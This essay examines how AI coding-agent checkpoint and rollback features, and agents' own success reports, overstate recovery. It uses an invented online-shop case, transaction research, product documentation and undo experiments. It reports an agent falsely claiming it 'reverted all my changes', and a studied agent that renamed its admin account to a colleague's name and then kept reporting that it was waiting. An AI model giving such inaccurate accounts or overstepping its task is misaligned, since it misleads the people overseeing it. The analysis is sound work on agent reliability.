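# How rollback features and agent success reports overstate recovery

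## What a rollback restores and what it leaves in place

Rollback returns a computer system to an earlier saved state, usually after a fault or a mistake. Database software has offered it for decades, and it has recently become common in AI agents. In these programs, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as editing files, running commands, querying databases and calling other companies' services. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists LangGraph, Cursor, Claude Code and Google ADK among the agent frameworks and coding assistants that let an operator rewind an agent to an earlier point and try again.

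After an agent does damage, the user normally learns about the repair from a notice that a restore has finished or a message from the agent that it reverted the change. Either can be accurate about the files and still give a false picture of the incident. Agents send money, write to people and delete records, and other people then act on the results. A saved copy of some files contains none of that. Vendors could close some of the gap between reported and actual recovery by building better rollback features, but not all of it.

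### An invented case: the shop's order records

A small online shop asks an agent to tidy its order records. The agent edits 6 files with its built-in editing tool and deletes 2 others with a shell command, an instruction that goes straight to the operating system. It drops a column from the live database, which removes one field, such as the delivery instructions, from every order. It decides that three customers overpaid and refunds each of them $40 through the shop's payment company. It then emails 12 customers about changes to their orders.

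The owner notices the mess in the files, realizes the agent misunderstood the job, and presses the restore button. As in some real coding products, the checkpoint covers only changes made with the editing tool. The 6 edited files return to their earlier contents, and a success message appears.

| What the agent did | Effects | Where the change sits | After the restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited files with its editing tool | 6 | The shop's files | Undone |
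| Deleted files by shell command | 2 | The shop's files | Files still missing |
| Dropped a database column | 1 | The shop's live database | Column still missing |
| Issued refunds of $40 | 3 | The payment company and the customers' accounts | Customers still hold $120 |
| Emailed customers | 12 | The customers' inboxes | Emails still there |

The restore undid 6 of these 24 effects. The count is crude, since one edited file counts the same as a column missing from every order, but anyone can check it.

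*Local state* is the files, database contents, process memory and conversation that the agent's own tool or platform holds and can copy. The shop's database is part of local state because it runs on the same platform as the agent. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of some part of local state, and *rollback* means restoring that copy. Vendors also call this rewind, restore, revert or undo. *Checkpoint coverage* is the set of changes that a checkpoint records and can therefore undo. In the shop, it consists of the 6 edits. An *external effect* is a change outside local state, such as a payment or a sent message. A *residual effect* is any consequence of the agent's action that remains after rollback, inside or outside local state. The shop has 18 residual effects, 3 local and 15 external.

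The rollback left 3 effects in place because its checkpoint copied too little. With more engineering and storage, the checkpoint could have covered the whole disk and the database, which would have brought back the 2 deleted files and the column and raised the number of undone effects from 6 to 9. No checkpoint, however large, could have undone the other 15. To restore something, a system needs a copy of it and the ability to write that copy over the current version, and the shop has neither for the payment company's ledger or a stranger's inbox. Even with both, it could not make a customer forget what they had read.

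### The output commit problem

Zheng and colleagues write that checkpoint and restore brings back local process state but cannot undo actions already performed on external services. They treat this as an instance of the *output commit problem*, a long-standing difficulty in distributed computing, and cite Strom and Yemini's 1985 paper on optimistic recovery and a 2002 survey of rollback-recovery protocols by Elnozahy and colleagues.

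That research concerns computers that exchange messages and occasionally crash. Each machine saves its state from time to time, and after a crash the failed machine returns to its last saved state and repeats the lost work. If other machines have already acted on messages from the lost work, they can roll back too, until all their states are consistent. This works only if every recipient of a message takes part in the rollback, and a printer, a bank or a human reader doesn't. Once the system has released output to one of these, it can't go back and act as if the release never happened. The solution is to hold each output until the system has stored enough information that no later crash can force it back to a point before the release.

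The standard for "safe" has to be stricter for an agent. Crash recovery assumes that the program was right and the machine failed, so a message is safe to release once the system can rebuild the state it was in when it sent the message. In the shop, nothing crashed; the agent carried out its plan, and the owner later wished it hadn't. A perfect record of the agent's state at the moment of the refunds does not return her $120. The refunds would have been safe to release only after someone with the authority to approve them had done so.

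Suppose the agent's refund and email tools put requests into an outbox, which the owner reviews at the end. If she rolls back before approving anything, the outbox empties, and with full coverage of local state all 24 effects disappear. If she approves the requests first and rolls back an hour later, she is at 9 again. Rollback can therefore cancel an external effect only while it is still a request in local state.

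### Real actions

The same boundary appears in database research on transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all, such as debiting one account and crediting another. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions in a transaction by what must happen to them if the transaction aborts. *Unprotected* actions, such as work on a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo *protected* actions, which include ordinary database operations. *Real* actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing, cannot be undone once they happen. Gray also counts committing a transaction as a real action.

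Software has to create protection, which it does by keeping a log. For every protected action, the log records the object changed, its old value and its new value. To undo a transaction, the system works backward through that transaction's records and restores the old values. Gray credited the invention to Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out after killing the Minotaur. The string let him retrace his path but could not undo the killing, just as a rollback leaves in place any changes to objects that are not protected.

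The shop's editing tool works on the same principle, since it saves a file's old contents before writing the new ones. A system could have protected the file deletion, but the shell command saved nothing from which to restore the 2 files. The database can keep the column by aborting the transaction that drops it, as long as that transaction is still open. After the commit, on Gray's rule, only a further transaction can alter the result, and it can restore the lost values only if someone has a copy.

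Gray prescribed delaying real actions until the transaction commits. The system keeps a list of the actions it intends to take and performs them only after the commit. Each action has an identifier, such as a sequence number, so that the system can discard duplicates if it has to go through the list again after a failure. The owner's outbox is a rough version of this, with her approval in place of the commit.

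Delaying an action doesn't work when the next step depends on an answer from outside. In Gray's own example, a customer calls a travel agent, who negotiates with airlines, car rental companies and hotels, hands over the tickets and bills a credit card. Each booking is a complete transaction for the company on the other end, and the agent cannot abort it afterwards. If the customer cancels the trip, the agent must make new transactions that reverse the old ones.

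The second difficulty is that a trip takes days or weeks to arrange. Systems ordinarily keep unfinished changes reversible by locking them so that nobody else can read or build on them. Gray noted that deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other forever, increase with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of their size. Thousands of week-long transactions holding locks would be unworkable. He proposed that a dormant transaction should hold no locks, and accepted that other people would see and use work that its owner might later want to reverse. An AI agent that orders goods or corresponds with suppliers is in much the same position as the travel agent.

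### Compensation and sagas

*Compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. Gray called a transaction that corrects an earlier one a compensating transaction. If an employer has underpaid someone, for example, the correction is another payment for the difference. Gray pointed out that bookkeepers worked this way long before computers. They never alter the books, but annotate the error and make a new entry.

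Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave the idea a definite form in 1987, in a model that they called the saga. A saga is a long piece of work that a designer has divided into ordinary transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits on its own. For each step the designer also supplies a compensating transaction, C₁ for T₁ and so on. If everything goes well, the system runs T₁ to Tₙ. If the work has to stop after step j, the system runs

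T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

so that the compensations undo the completed steps from the latest to the earliest. Each step is all-or-nothing. The saga as a whole is not, because other people can see the result of a step as soon as it commits, perhaps long before the saga finishes or turns back.

In the shop, the three refunds would be T₁ to T₃, and each compensation would charge the customer $40 again. If all three charges go through, the shop has its $120 and each customer's balance is where it began. The customers' card statements will still show a refund and a new charge that need explaining, and a bank may refuse a charge because the customer has already spent the money or closed the account. Emails are harder to compensate for, because the closest option is a second email that corrects the first, and some of the 12 customers will have acted on the first one by then. Offsetting all 15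 external effects takes 15 new ones, each of which could also go wrong.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes compensation as undoing a transaction's effects semantically, without physically restoring an earlier state. The result is a consistent state, but it may differ from the one the system would have reached if the original transaction had never run. Some transactions can't be fully compensated. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Compensating Transactions*, gives the firing of a missile and certain money transfers as examples.

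Physical restoration can erase later work, so it isn't always the stronger tool, even where it is available. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz wanted to undo a transaction while leaving intact its *dependent* transactions, the ones that had read values it wrote. Physical restoration doesn't preserve them. If the shop's platform copies the database every night and the owner restores last night's copy at noon, the column returns, but every order that customers placed that morning disappears. Similarly, if a colleague corrected one of the 6 files after the agent edited it, restoring the old version overwrites the colleague's correction too.

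Suppose an agent wrongly reduces a stock count from 100 to 90, and a customer then buys one item, leaving 89. An undo that writes back the old value sets the count to 100, which ignores the sale. An undo that adds back the 10 gives the correct count, 99. Gray described this method for objects that programs change only by adding and subtracting. If the log records the difference instead of the old value, one party can undo its change without disturbing anybody else's. He added that nobody knew how far the method would generalise. Most of an agent's changes, such as rewording a file or restructuring a table, do not add to or subtract from a number.

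All of these methods need a list of what happened. Gray wanted every completed sub-transaction to return the name and parameters of its compensation. He also wanted users to be able to see the log of these, so that they would know what they had done and what they still had to undo. For cases with no automatic compensation, he suggested that the software might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this", which would be better than the shop's success message.

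Such a list is harder to produce for an agent. A saga's designer knows the steps in advance and writes compensations for them, whereas an agent decides its steps as it goes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) observes that agent frameworks often do not record which effects they have already released. Rollback can also delete whatever record exists. If the shop's checkpoint had included the conversation, the restore would have deleted the agent's own account of the three refunds, and the agent might well have issued them again.

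### How much rollback there is for agents

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on information kept from earlier sessions, such as stored preferences, task lists and permissions. It separates three operations that the literature tends to call simply "rollback". *Internal-state rollback* reverts something the agent has stored, such as a wrong fact in its memory. *Workflow rollback* runs compensating actions for a multi-step task that stopped partway, as a saga does. *External-effect rollback* undoes a completed side effect, such as a payment.

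In the shop, deleting the agent's stored note that three customers had overpaid would be internal-state rollback. Even if this worked perfectly, it would not reverse any of the refunds. Backing out of the clean-up after the second refund would be workflow rollback, and trying to recover the $120 after all three would be an attempt at external-effect rollback.

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that only 27, about 6%, expose a rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. They did not divide the 27 among the three operations, but they judge that external-effect rollback is rarer than the total suggests. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after a corruption or what resources it used.

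Ding and colleagues call the figure of 27 an estimate with a margin of several works, because a second coder independently labelled 236 of the works and the two coders agreed on the rollback label for only 11 of the 19 that either had marked. The denominator also includes surveys, benchmarks and some older cognitive science papers, which would not contain a rollback mechanism, so the result does not mean that 6% of agents can roll back. However, most of the search rounds targeted governance, rollback and related topics, which should have raised the number. The comparison with retrieval would hold under any plausible recount. The survey does not measure how common rollback is in commercial products, where vendors add features without publishing papers about them.

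Restoring local state may not be enough for recovery, even if every agent has a good way to do it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded where the earliest fault entered and whether restoring the agents' own state to the moment before it would have been sufficient. Restoring that state would have been sufficient in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have followed again.

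A separate instance of a language model judged each run by following a written protocol, and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, which rarely called for changing anything in the outside world. So the 35 provides a good deal of evidence about faults that repeat themselves, but little about external effects such as refunds and emails.

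In one of the study's examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still under the wrong name. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, had changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues note that restoring the agent's own state would not have fixed the account.

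### What a claim of recovery covers, and what stands behind it

Ding and colleagues found no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent in the literature they searched, though people and products still use the word. A *recovery claim* is any statement by an interface, an agent or a company that something was or was not restored, or that it can or cannot be. How useful such a claim is depends on what it covers and what anyone checked before making it.

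The shop's success message is accurate for the 6 edited files, because the software has just written their old contents back. But the message omits this limit, and an owner who has just watched an agent wreck her records will naturally take "restored" to mean that all the damage has been undone.

If the agent writes, "I have reverted all my changes," that statement is a *work report*, the agent's own account of what it did and what state things are in. Read normally, it covers all 24 effects, but the recorded state of the system contradicts it for 18 of them, which makes it a *false success*. The agent may not have checked anything, since a language model can produce that sentence from the conversation alone.

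The same two questions apply to pessimistic claims. If the agent reports that the dropped column can't be recovered, the owner should ask whether the agent looked for a backup or just assumed there was none.

In the shop, checking would not take long. Someone could list the directory to see whether the 2 deleted files are there, query the order table for the column, and look for the refunds in the payment company's ledger and the 12 messages in the mail provider's log. The restore touched only one of these four places.

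## What checkpoint products promise and exclude

The shop's restore button works like the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which saves a copy of a file before its own editing tools change it but not before a shell command changes it. Some competing products have the same limit, others save more, and some makers don't make clear what their products save. Documentation can establish what a maker promises and excludes, but not whether the restore works as described.

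### One checkpoint, step by step

Suppose the shop's owner gives the job to Claude Code. According to Anthropic, each prompt she sends creates a checkpoint. Anthropic explains in its guide to the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building programs on Claude Code, that the software backs up a file just before the Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool modifies it, rather than copying the whole project. The software therefore saves the old contents of the 6 edited files one at a time, as the agent reaches them. The agent deletes the other 2 files with a shell command, which uses none of these tools, so the software doesn't back them up.

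To go back, the owner types `/rewind` or presses Esc twice, picks one of her earlier prompts from a list, and chooses what to restore. The options include "Restore code and conversation", "Restore conversation" and "Restore code". If she restores the code, Claude Code writes the old contents back over the 6 files and deletes any files that its editing tools have created since. The 2 deleted files stay missing. Anthropic warns on its checkpoints page that rewind cannot undo changes that shell commands make to files.

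The SDK guide makes an exception for files that an editing tool has already modified in the main conversation. Rewinding also reverses what a shell command did to those files, presumably because the software replaces the whole file. Whether the owner can reverse a command therefore depends on which files the agent happened to edit in the same session. The menu helps her only if the editing tools changed nothing after the chosen prompt. In that case, the two options that restore code disappear, so she can see that there is nothing to restore. In the shop the tools did change something, so the options appear, and Anthropic describes no warning about the 2 deletions.

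Checkpoints also miss some edits made by the agent's own tools. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent, a separate helper agent, and rewinding usually doesn't undo a subagent's edits. Rewinding also skips symbolic and hard links, which are extra names for a file that exists elsewhere. The user then sees "Restored the code, but skipped N files", and can find out which files only if debug logging was already on. Anthropic made rewinding skip these links because, before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through them, so undoing changes in one project could alter a file outside it.

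The owner must also decide whether to restore the conversation, and neither choice leaves the agent with a correct understanding of what has happened. Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has a similar menu, and its *Rewind* page advises users who revert only the code that they may need to tell the model the files have changed. If they rewind the conversation as well, the model loses all memory of the removed exchanges. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, rewinds both whenever a user restores a checkpoint, so that the agent's understanding "matches the restored file state", according to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*. In the shop, rewinding both would erase the agent's record of the refunds.

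### What the other products copy

Much like Claude Code, Kiro's checkpoints and Gemini CLI's `/rewind` command save the files that the agent's editing tools change. The chat in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, takes a snapshot of the affected files in the open project before it processes each request. To restore a snapshot, the user hovers over an earlier request, selects "Restore Checkpoint" and confirms, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. Cursor, a code editor with an agent built in, also has a "Restore Checkpoint" button. Its checkpoints track "only Agent changes", but it is unclear whether that includes changes made by shell commands the agent runs.

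A second group of products copies the project folder with Git, the version control program developers use to keep a history of their code, and stores the copies apart from the developer's own history. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a snapshot after every tool use, including shell commands. Gemini CLI's separate `/restore` command relies on a snapshot of the whole project taken before an editing tool runs. Google's *Checkpointing* notes that the feature is off by default. OpenCode, another coding agent, compares the folder before and after each step of its work and can restore the files that changed.

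Restoring a copy of the folder would recover the shop's 2 deleted files, but it can also erase a colleague's work. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz described the same trade-off for databases. GitHub has tried both approaches in Copilot CLI, its agent for the terminal. It warned that rewinding in an earlier version reverted every later change in the workspace, including the user's manual edits and the results of shell commands, deleted any new files, and could not be undone.

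According to GitHub, the current version restores only the files that Copilot changed. It compares each file with what Copilot last wrote and skips any that differ, which preserves a colleague's later correction but also any remaining agent mistakes in that file. Copilot then displays how many files it restored and notes any that it skipped, which is more detail than the shop's success message gives. But the same GitHub page still carries the old warning that rewinding reverts the whole workspace, including manual edits and shell changes, so a user who reads all of it cannot tell whether her own edits are safe.

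In the table below, "implied" means that the answer follows from the maker's description of the mechanism, but the maker does not state it.

| Product | Edits by the agent's tools | File changes by shell commands | Files outside the project | Databases and external services | Other people's edits | How long checkpoints last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Yes, except most subagents' edits | No, unless a tool edited the same file | Not stated | No (implied) | Kept, except in files the agent edited | 100 most recent, for about 30 days |
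| Cursor | Yes | Unclear | Not stated | No (implied) | Not tracked | Automatic deletion, no period given |
| Microsoft's VS Code | Yes | No | No (implied) | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI | Yes, up to 10 MB per file and 500 files per turn | Contradictory | Not stated | No (implied) | Contradictory | Not stated |
| Google's Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Yes | No | Not stated | No (implied) | Not undone | Not stated |
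| Google's Gemini CLI, `/restore` | Yes | Yes (implied) | No (implied) | No (implied) | Overwritten (implied) | Not stated |
| Kiro | Yes | No | Not stated | No (implied) | Overwritten in files the agent edited | Current session |
| OpenCode | Yes, in completed steps | Yes (implied), except files Git ignores | No | No | Overwritten in files the agent changed | Not stated |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No (implied) | Not stated | Across editor sessions |

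The Gemini CLI rows no longer apply to many individual users. Google announced that the program would stop serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on June 18, 2026. Google said it was moving them to a successor, Antigravity CLI.

The products differ most over shell commands. None of them covers databases or external services, and only Microsoft and OpenCode say so explicitly. Microsoft tells users that a checkpoint doesn't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services, and directs them to the external service's own recovery controls. Users of the other products have to infer this from the word "files". Replit can offer more because it runs the database itself, but its rollback reverts the database only if the user chooses that.

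The last column matters because people often notice damage late. With Claude Code's default settings, an owner who discovers missing files a week later can still rewind if she has sent no more than 100 prompts in that session since the loss. After the snapshots expire, the attempt can fail with an accurate message, "No files were restored". Kiro's terminal program has a separate, experimental feature that deletes all its checkpoints when the session ends, according to Kiro's *Checkpointing*. The feature's ordinary restore also keeps files created after the checkpoint, and removing them requires a "hard" restore.

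### The promises beside the exclusions

When checkpoints came to VS Code in August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that users could "restore workspace state and chat history to previous points". Microsoft's documentation lists only the affected files and the chat. A developer could reasonably count installed packages or a running test database as part of "workspace state", but checkpoints restore neither if a terminal command changed it.

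The same command can also do different things in different products. In Claude Code, `/rewind` can restore files. In Kiro's terminal program, it starts a new conversation from an earlier point without changing any files. In Copilot CLI, `/rewind` is another name for `/undo`, and in an earlier version either command reverted the entire workspace. Someone who switches tools and uses the command out of habit could lose work or fail to recover it.

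In *Never lose your way*, Kiro's launch post, Vogel and Kiuna write that Kiro "rolls back everything", which they define as the agent's file changes and the conversation. They warn that restoring a file discards anyone else's later edits to it, and advise readers to keep using version control. Their examples still go beyond these limits. The post encourages readers to experiment with a new library because the checkpoint is there if they need it, but installing a library usually means running a shell command, and Kiro's documentation says that its checkpoints don't track the file changes such commands make.

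Cline's documentation goes further, saying that with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". It recommends that users let the agent edit files and run commands without asking for approval, review the result at the end, and restore if something is wrong. For files, this advice is sounder than it would be in Claude Code, because Cline takes a snapshot after each command. But a command can also call a payment service or alter a live database, and restoring the project's files undoes neither. If a user followed Cline's advice, a shell command could issue a refund without the user's approval, and restoring a checkpoint would not recover the money.

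This kind of encouragement is common. Salesforce's *Checkpoints*, which covers its Agentforce coding tool, says checkpoints let users "experiment confidently", and Google says its own let them "safely experiment". If users follow such advice, they will review less and approve more, which would increase external effects even as file mistakes become easier to undo. No figures from these makers show how much users change their habits.

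Rollback can also fail because the software never took a snapshot. Tabnine, which makes a similar terminal agent, warns that checkpointing will "silently fail" if Git is missing. OpenCode describes its capture as "best effort". If a capture fails, OpenCode logs the failure and the agent carries on, so a later undo may remove the conversation but leave the files unchanged. Changes from a step that the user interrupted may also remain after an undo. This is a problem because a user who sees an agent deleting the wrong files will naturally interrupt it and then try to undo the changes.

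### Faults that makers confirmed, and a withdrawn command

Some restores have destroyed work. In *Critical Data Loss Bug*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user reported that undo had deleted files in a project on a remote machine. The company confirmed that it was already tracking an issue in which undo deletes files instead of reverting them, and that a few users had seen similar behavior. In the remote case, old state from the agent's session leaked into what undo acted on. The company advised users to commit their work to Git often, before rolling back any of the agent's changes, until a fix arrived.

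In a second thread, *Rejecting suggested changes can delete the entire file*, Cursor acknowledged a critical bug affecting many users and said it could not give a date for a fix. These replies confirm that the faults were real, but they don't show how often restores went wrong, since satisfied users have no reason to post.

Cursor deliberately omits the Restore Checkpoint button for agents running in the cloud. When a user in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* could not find it, staff explained that these agents make their changes in a remote environment, not in the user's local workspace.

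OpenAI withdrew the undo command from Codex, its coding agent. The help text used to read "/undo asks Codex to revert the last changes", and the feature was on by default. OpenAI then switched it off by default and disabled the command, in a code change titled "un-ship undo", and removed it from the documentation. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) reduced what was left to a command that only reports, accurately, that the feature is unavailable.

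Users of the Codex desktop app can still reverse changes through Git. According to OpenAI's *Codex app features*, they can view the changed lines and revert a section or a whole file. They can also limit the view to the agent's latest turn. One advantage over a restore button is that users see exactly which lines they are about to revert, but this method covers only files that Git can compare.

### The makers' reply, and what users believe

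The makers can answer that they document the limits and don't present checkpoints as a replacement for version control. Anthropic says it designed them for quick recovery within a session and recommends Git for permanent history. Cursor says checkpoints are not version control. OpenCode calls its snapshots a convenience and tells users not to treat them as a substitute for Git commits or backups. For its earlier Copilot CLI, GitHub also listed three Git commands users could run to check whether a rollback had worked.

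This is a good answer to any charge of concealment, but it does less to solve the owner's problem. If she had committed her files to Git before the agent started, she could recover the 2 deleted files, which would raise the number of undone effects from 6 to 8 of 24. She still couldn't use Git to undo the dropped column, the refunds or the emails, because Git doesn't store them either. Advice to use version control addresses the gaps in file coverage and can leave the impression that there are no others. Microsoft's advice to use the external service's own controls is more useful.

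The owner sees the words "Restore code" when she needs help, but the exclusions are on a web page she may never have opened, so she may plausibly expect a restore to cover more than it does. None of these documents measures what users think a restore covers, so the claim that the interfaces mislead people is an inference from their wording and from incidents. The Cursor threads do little to support that claim, because those users correctly expected undo to return their files to an earlier state and the software failed to do so.

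A simple study could settle this. Researchers could show developers a session like the shop's, with the product's real menu, and ask which of the 24 effects a restore would reverse. If most people picked only the 6 edited files, the short labels would be harmless. If they also picked the deleted files or the column, a second group could answer after reading the limitations page, to test whether documentation corrects the mistake. Experience would probably matter a great deal. Professional programmers are likely to know that a file snapshot can't recall an email, but they may well guess wrong about shell commands, since products handle them differently.

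### What a backup vendor claims

Companies that sell backup software have begun to cite these limits as a reason to buy other products. In *AI Resilience Part 5* (December 2026), Anant Chintamaneni, chief product officer of the backup company HYCU, describes an agent that wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity in a customer database. A planning system then recalculates the quarterly forecast, and a workflow in a third system reassigns staff. Meanwhile, a salesperson adds notes from a customer meeting to the same record. Chintamaneni argues that undoing only the agent's action would not correct the forecast or the staffing plan, and that restoring the old record may overwrite the salesperson's notes.

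The argument is sound but limited, and it applies the problem of dependent transactions to office software. It is also a sales argument that rests on an imagined case. HYCU defines recovery as working out what should be true now and then closing the gap, so somebody has to decide what the forecast and the staffing plan should be. Chintamaneni accepts that some actions need a compensating action or a correction. The menu on the same web page advertises the company's platform with the words "Recover any workload, anywhere, in minutes". If "workload" means the data in an application that HYCU backs up, the slogan may be true, but it would not cover the shop's refunds or emails.

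## Experiments on whether undo commands undo

Researchers can test whether an undo works by making a change, running the undo and comparing the result with what was there before. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) did this in *Can You Undo It?* for files, Git, a database and three web browsers. Many of the undo procedures worked, but several destroyed work that somebody else had done in the meantime. In one of those cases, the comparison still showed a perfect match.

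### Conditions for an exact undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the change. Whoever performs the undo must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

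The shop's 6 edited files meet all three conditions if nobody has used them since, but the refunds fail the last two. A good audit log often leaves people in the same position, because it records what happened but gives no way to reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi derive five classes of agent action, R0 to R4, from these conditions and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
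|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act freely | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that nobody outside has seen | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Changing who can access an account |
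| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act without explicit approval | Sending an email |

An action is classified by its worst effect, and any action the software does not recognize counts as R4. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is also R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. So the shop's 12 emails are R4, as are the 2 files the agent deleted without a copy. The classes assume that each tool works as intended, so they would not have revealed the faults Cursor confirmed in its undo feature.

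The software that Waghmare and Sufi released only assigns classes. It doesn't make backups or reverse anything, so they wrote the recovery procedures for their tests separately.

### Files that someone else has edited

For the file tests, a script made the agent's edit to a short text file, and in some cases another writer then edited the file. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first writes the whole saved copy back. The second does so only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit, much as GitHub describes for the current Copilot CLI. The third is a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

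| After the agent's edit | Write back the whole copy | Write back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the file | Original text returned | Original text returned | Original text returned |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later edit erased | Declined, both edits stayed | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later edit erased | Declined, both edits stayed | Declined, both edits stayed |

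The results were the same for all four test files, which differed only in their characters and line endings. Writing back the whole copy erased the later edit in all 8 cases that had one. The simplest restore buttons also write back the whole copy. In these cases the procedure worked as designed and returned the file to its starting contents.

When the cautious methods decline to restore a file, the agent's mistake stays there until a person fixes it. A merge can also go wrong in ways these tests did not check. In a program, edits in separate parts of the file can depend on each other, so removing one may break another even though the text merges cleanly.

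Waghmare and Sufi also tested edits with no saved copy available. The system treated every such edit as R4 and held it back. OpenCode, by contrast, logs a failed snapshot and lets the agent continue.

### A database identical to its starting state

The loss is harder to notice in a database. Suppose the shop's agent creates an unrequested table called `delivery_slots`. A colleague finds it, assumes it is the new place to record delivery times, and enters one customer's requested time. The owner then undoes the agent's change in the obvious way, by dropping the table, which also deletes the customer's requested time.

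| Moment | Tables in the database | Rows in `delivery_slots` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | `orders` | No such table |
| After the agent acts | `orders`, `delivery_slots` | 0 |
| After the colleague's entry | `orders`, `delivery_slots` | 1 |
| After the undo | `orders` | No such table |

The database ends exactly as it began, so a check that compares it with its state before the agent acted will pass. But the customer's delivery time is gone, and the check can't detect the loss because the starting state dates from before the colleague entered it.

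Waghmare and Sufi ran this sequence in SQLite, a widely used database program, with two sets of test text. Both times, the tables and rows matched the starting state and the later row had disappeared.

The match is misleading because a full restore removes the colleague's change along with the agent's. The owner wants to undo only the agent's change, leaving the database as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. If the colleague's change made any lasting difference, that state is not the starting state. So once somebody else has done work worth keeping, an exact match with the starting state means that the undo destroyed it.

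Sometimes S + C doesn't exist. If the colleague's row is in a table the agent created, the row can't survive without the table. Waghmare and Sufi also tried a guard that checks for later rows before dropping anything. Both times, it found the row and left the table in place so that a person could decide where the row belonged.

An undo can reach S + C when the agent and the colleague have changed different rows. The tool that Waghmare and Sufi used to update rows commits each change before it returns an answer, so a later `ROLLBACK` command found no open transaction to cancel. They instead saved the old value beforehand and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. When somebody had since changed another row, this procedure reversed the agent's change and kept the other one in both trials. Simply comparing the database with its starting state would have marked this complete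 success as a failure. When somebody had changed the same row, the newer value stayed.

To tell whether an undo worked, testers therefore need to check separately that the agent's change is gone and that later work is still there. Waghmare and Sufi recommend the same.

The SQLite tests also show why creating a table belongs in R2 rather than R1. If the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite creates an internal table to keep count, and that internal table remains, empty, after the user drops the original table. Most people would accept this leftover, but dropping the table does not return the database to exactly its earlier state.

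### Undoing a Git commit

Makers of coding agents often recommend Git as a backup for their checkpoints, so it matters whether Git's own undo works. A commit is a saved step in a project's history. Waghmare and Sufi's registry of tools rates committing as R1, on the grounds that a *soft reset* reverses it. A soft reset moves the branch back to an earlier commit without changing the files.

In the ordinary case, the soft reset restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. It failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps a few small marker files that record which other line of work is coming in. The undo restored the branch, the files and the list of changes ready to commit, but the markers were missing in both trials. Without them, Git records the user's next commit as an ordinary one, with no connection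 to the other line of work.

In another failure, the agent commits, a colleague commits after it, and someone then runs the usual undo, which moves the branch back by one commit. This removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk in both trials, so the work was recoverable. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest blocked the undo and preserved the colleague's commit.

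### Text in a closed browser tab

Some agents work through a web browser, where closing a tab can discard a half-written message. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tab, and reopened it with the browser's command for restoring closed tabs. The pages differed in how they stored the text.

| How the page stored the draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not stored | Full draft | Nothing |
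| Plain text box, stored for that tab only | Full draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, stored after every change | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, stored after the first edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, not stored | Nothing | Nothing |

Typing the page's address into a new tab recovered less. In all three browsers, the full text came back only if the page had stored every change. If it had stored only the first edit, the user got an early draft, which is easy to mistake for the finished one.

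Waghmare and Sufi ran Safari on an ordinary desktop and the other two browsers without a visible window, so the difference may not come from the browsers. Even so, the results make it hard to give "close tab" a single class. The registry rates closing the browser R3, and the person who reviewed its ratings chose R4. On a page that stores every change, it could reasonably be R1.

### How far to trust the classes

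The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software. It rates 333 of them R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. These are draft ratings that Waghmare wrote with AI assistance.

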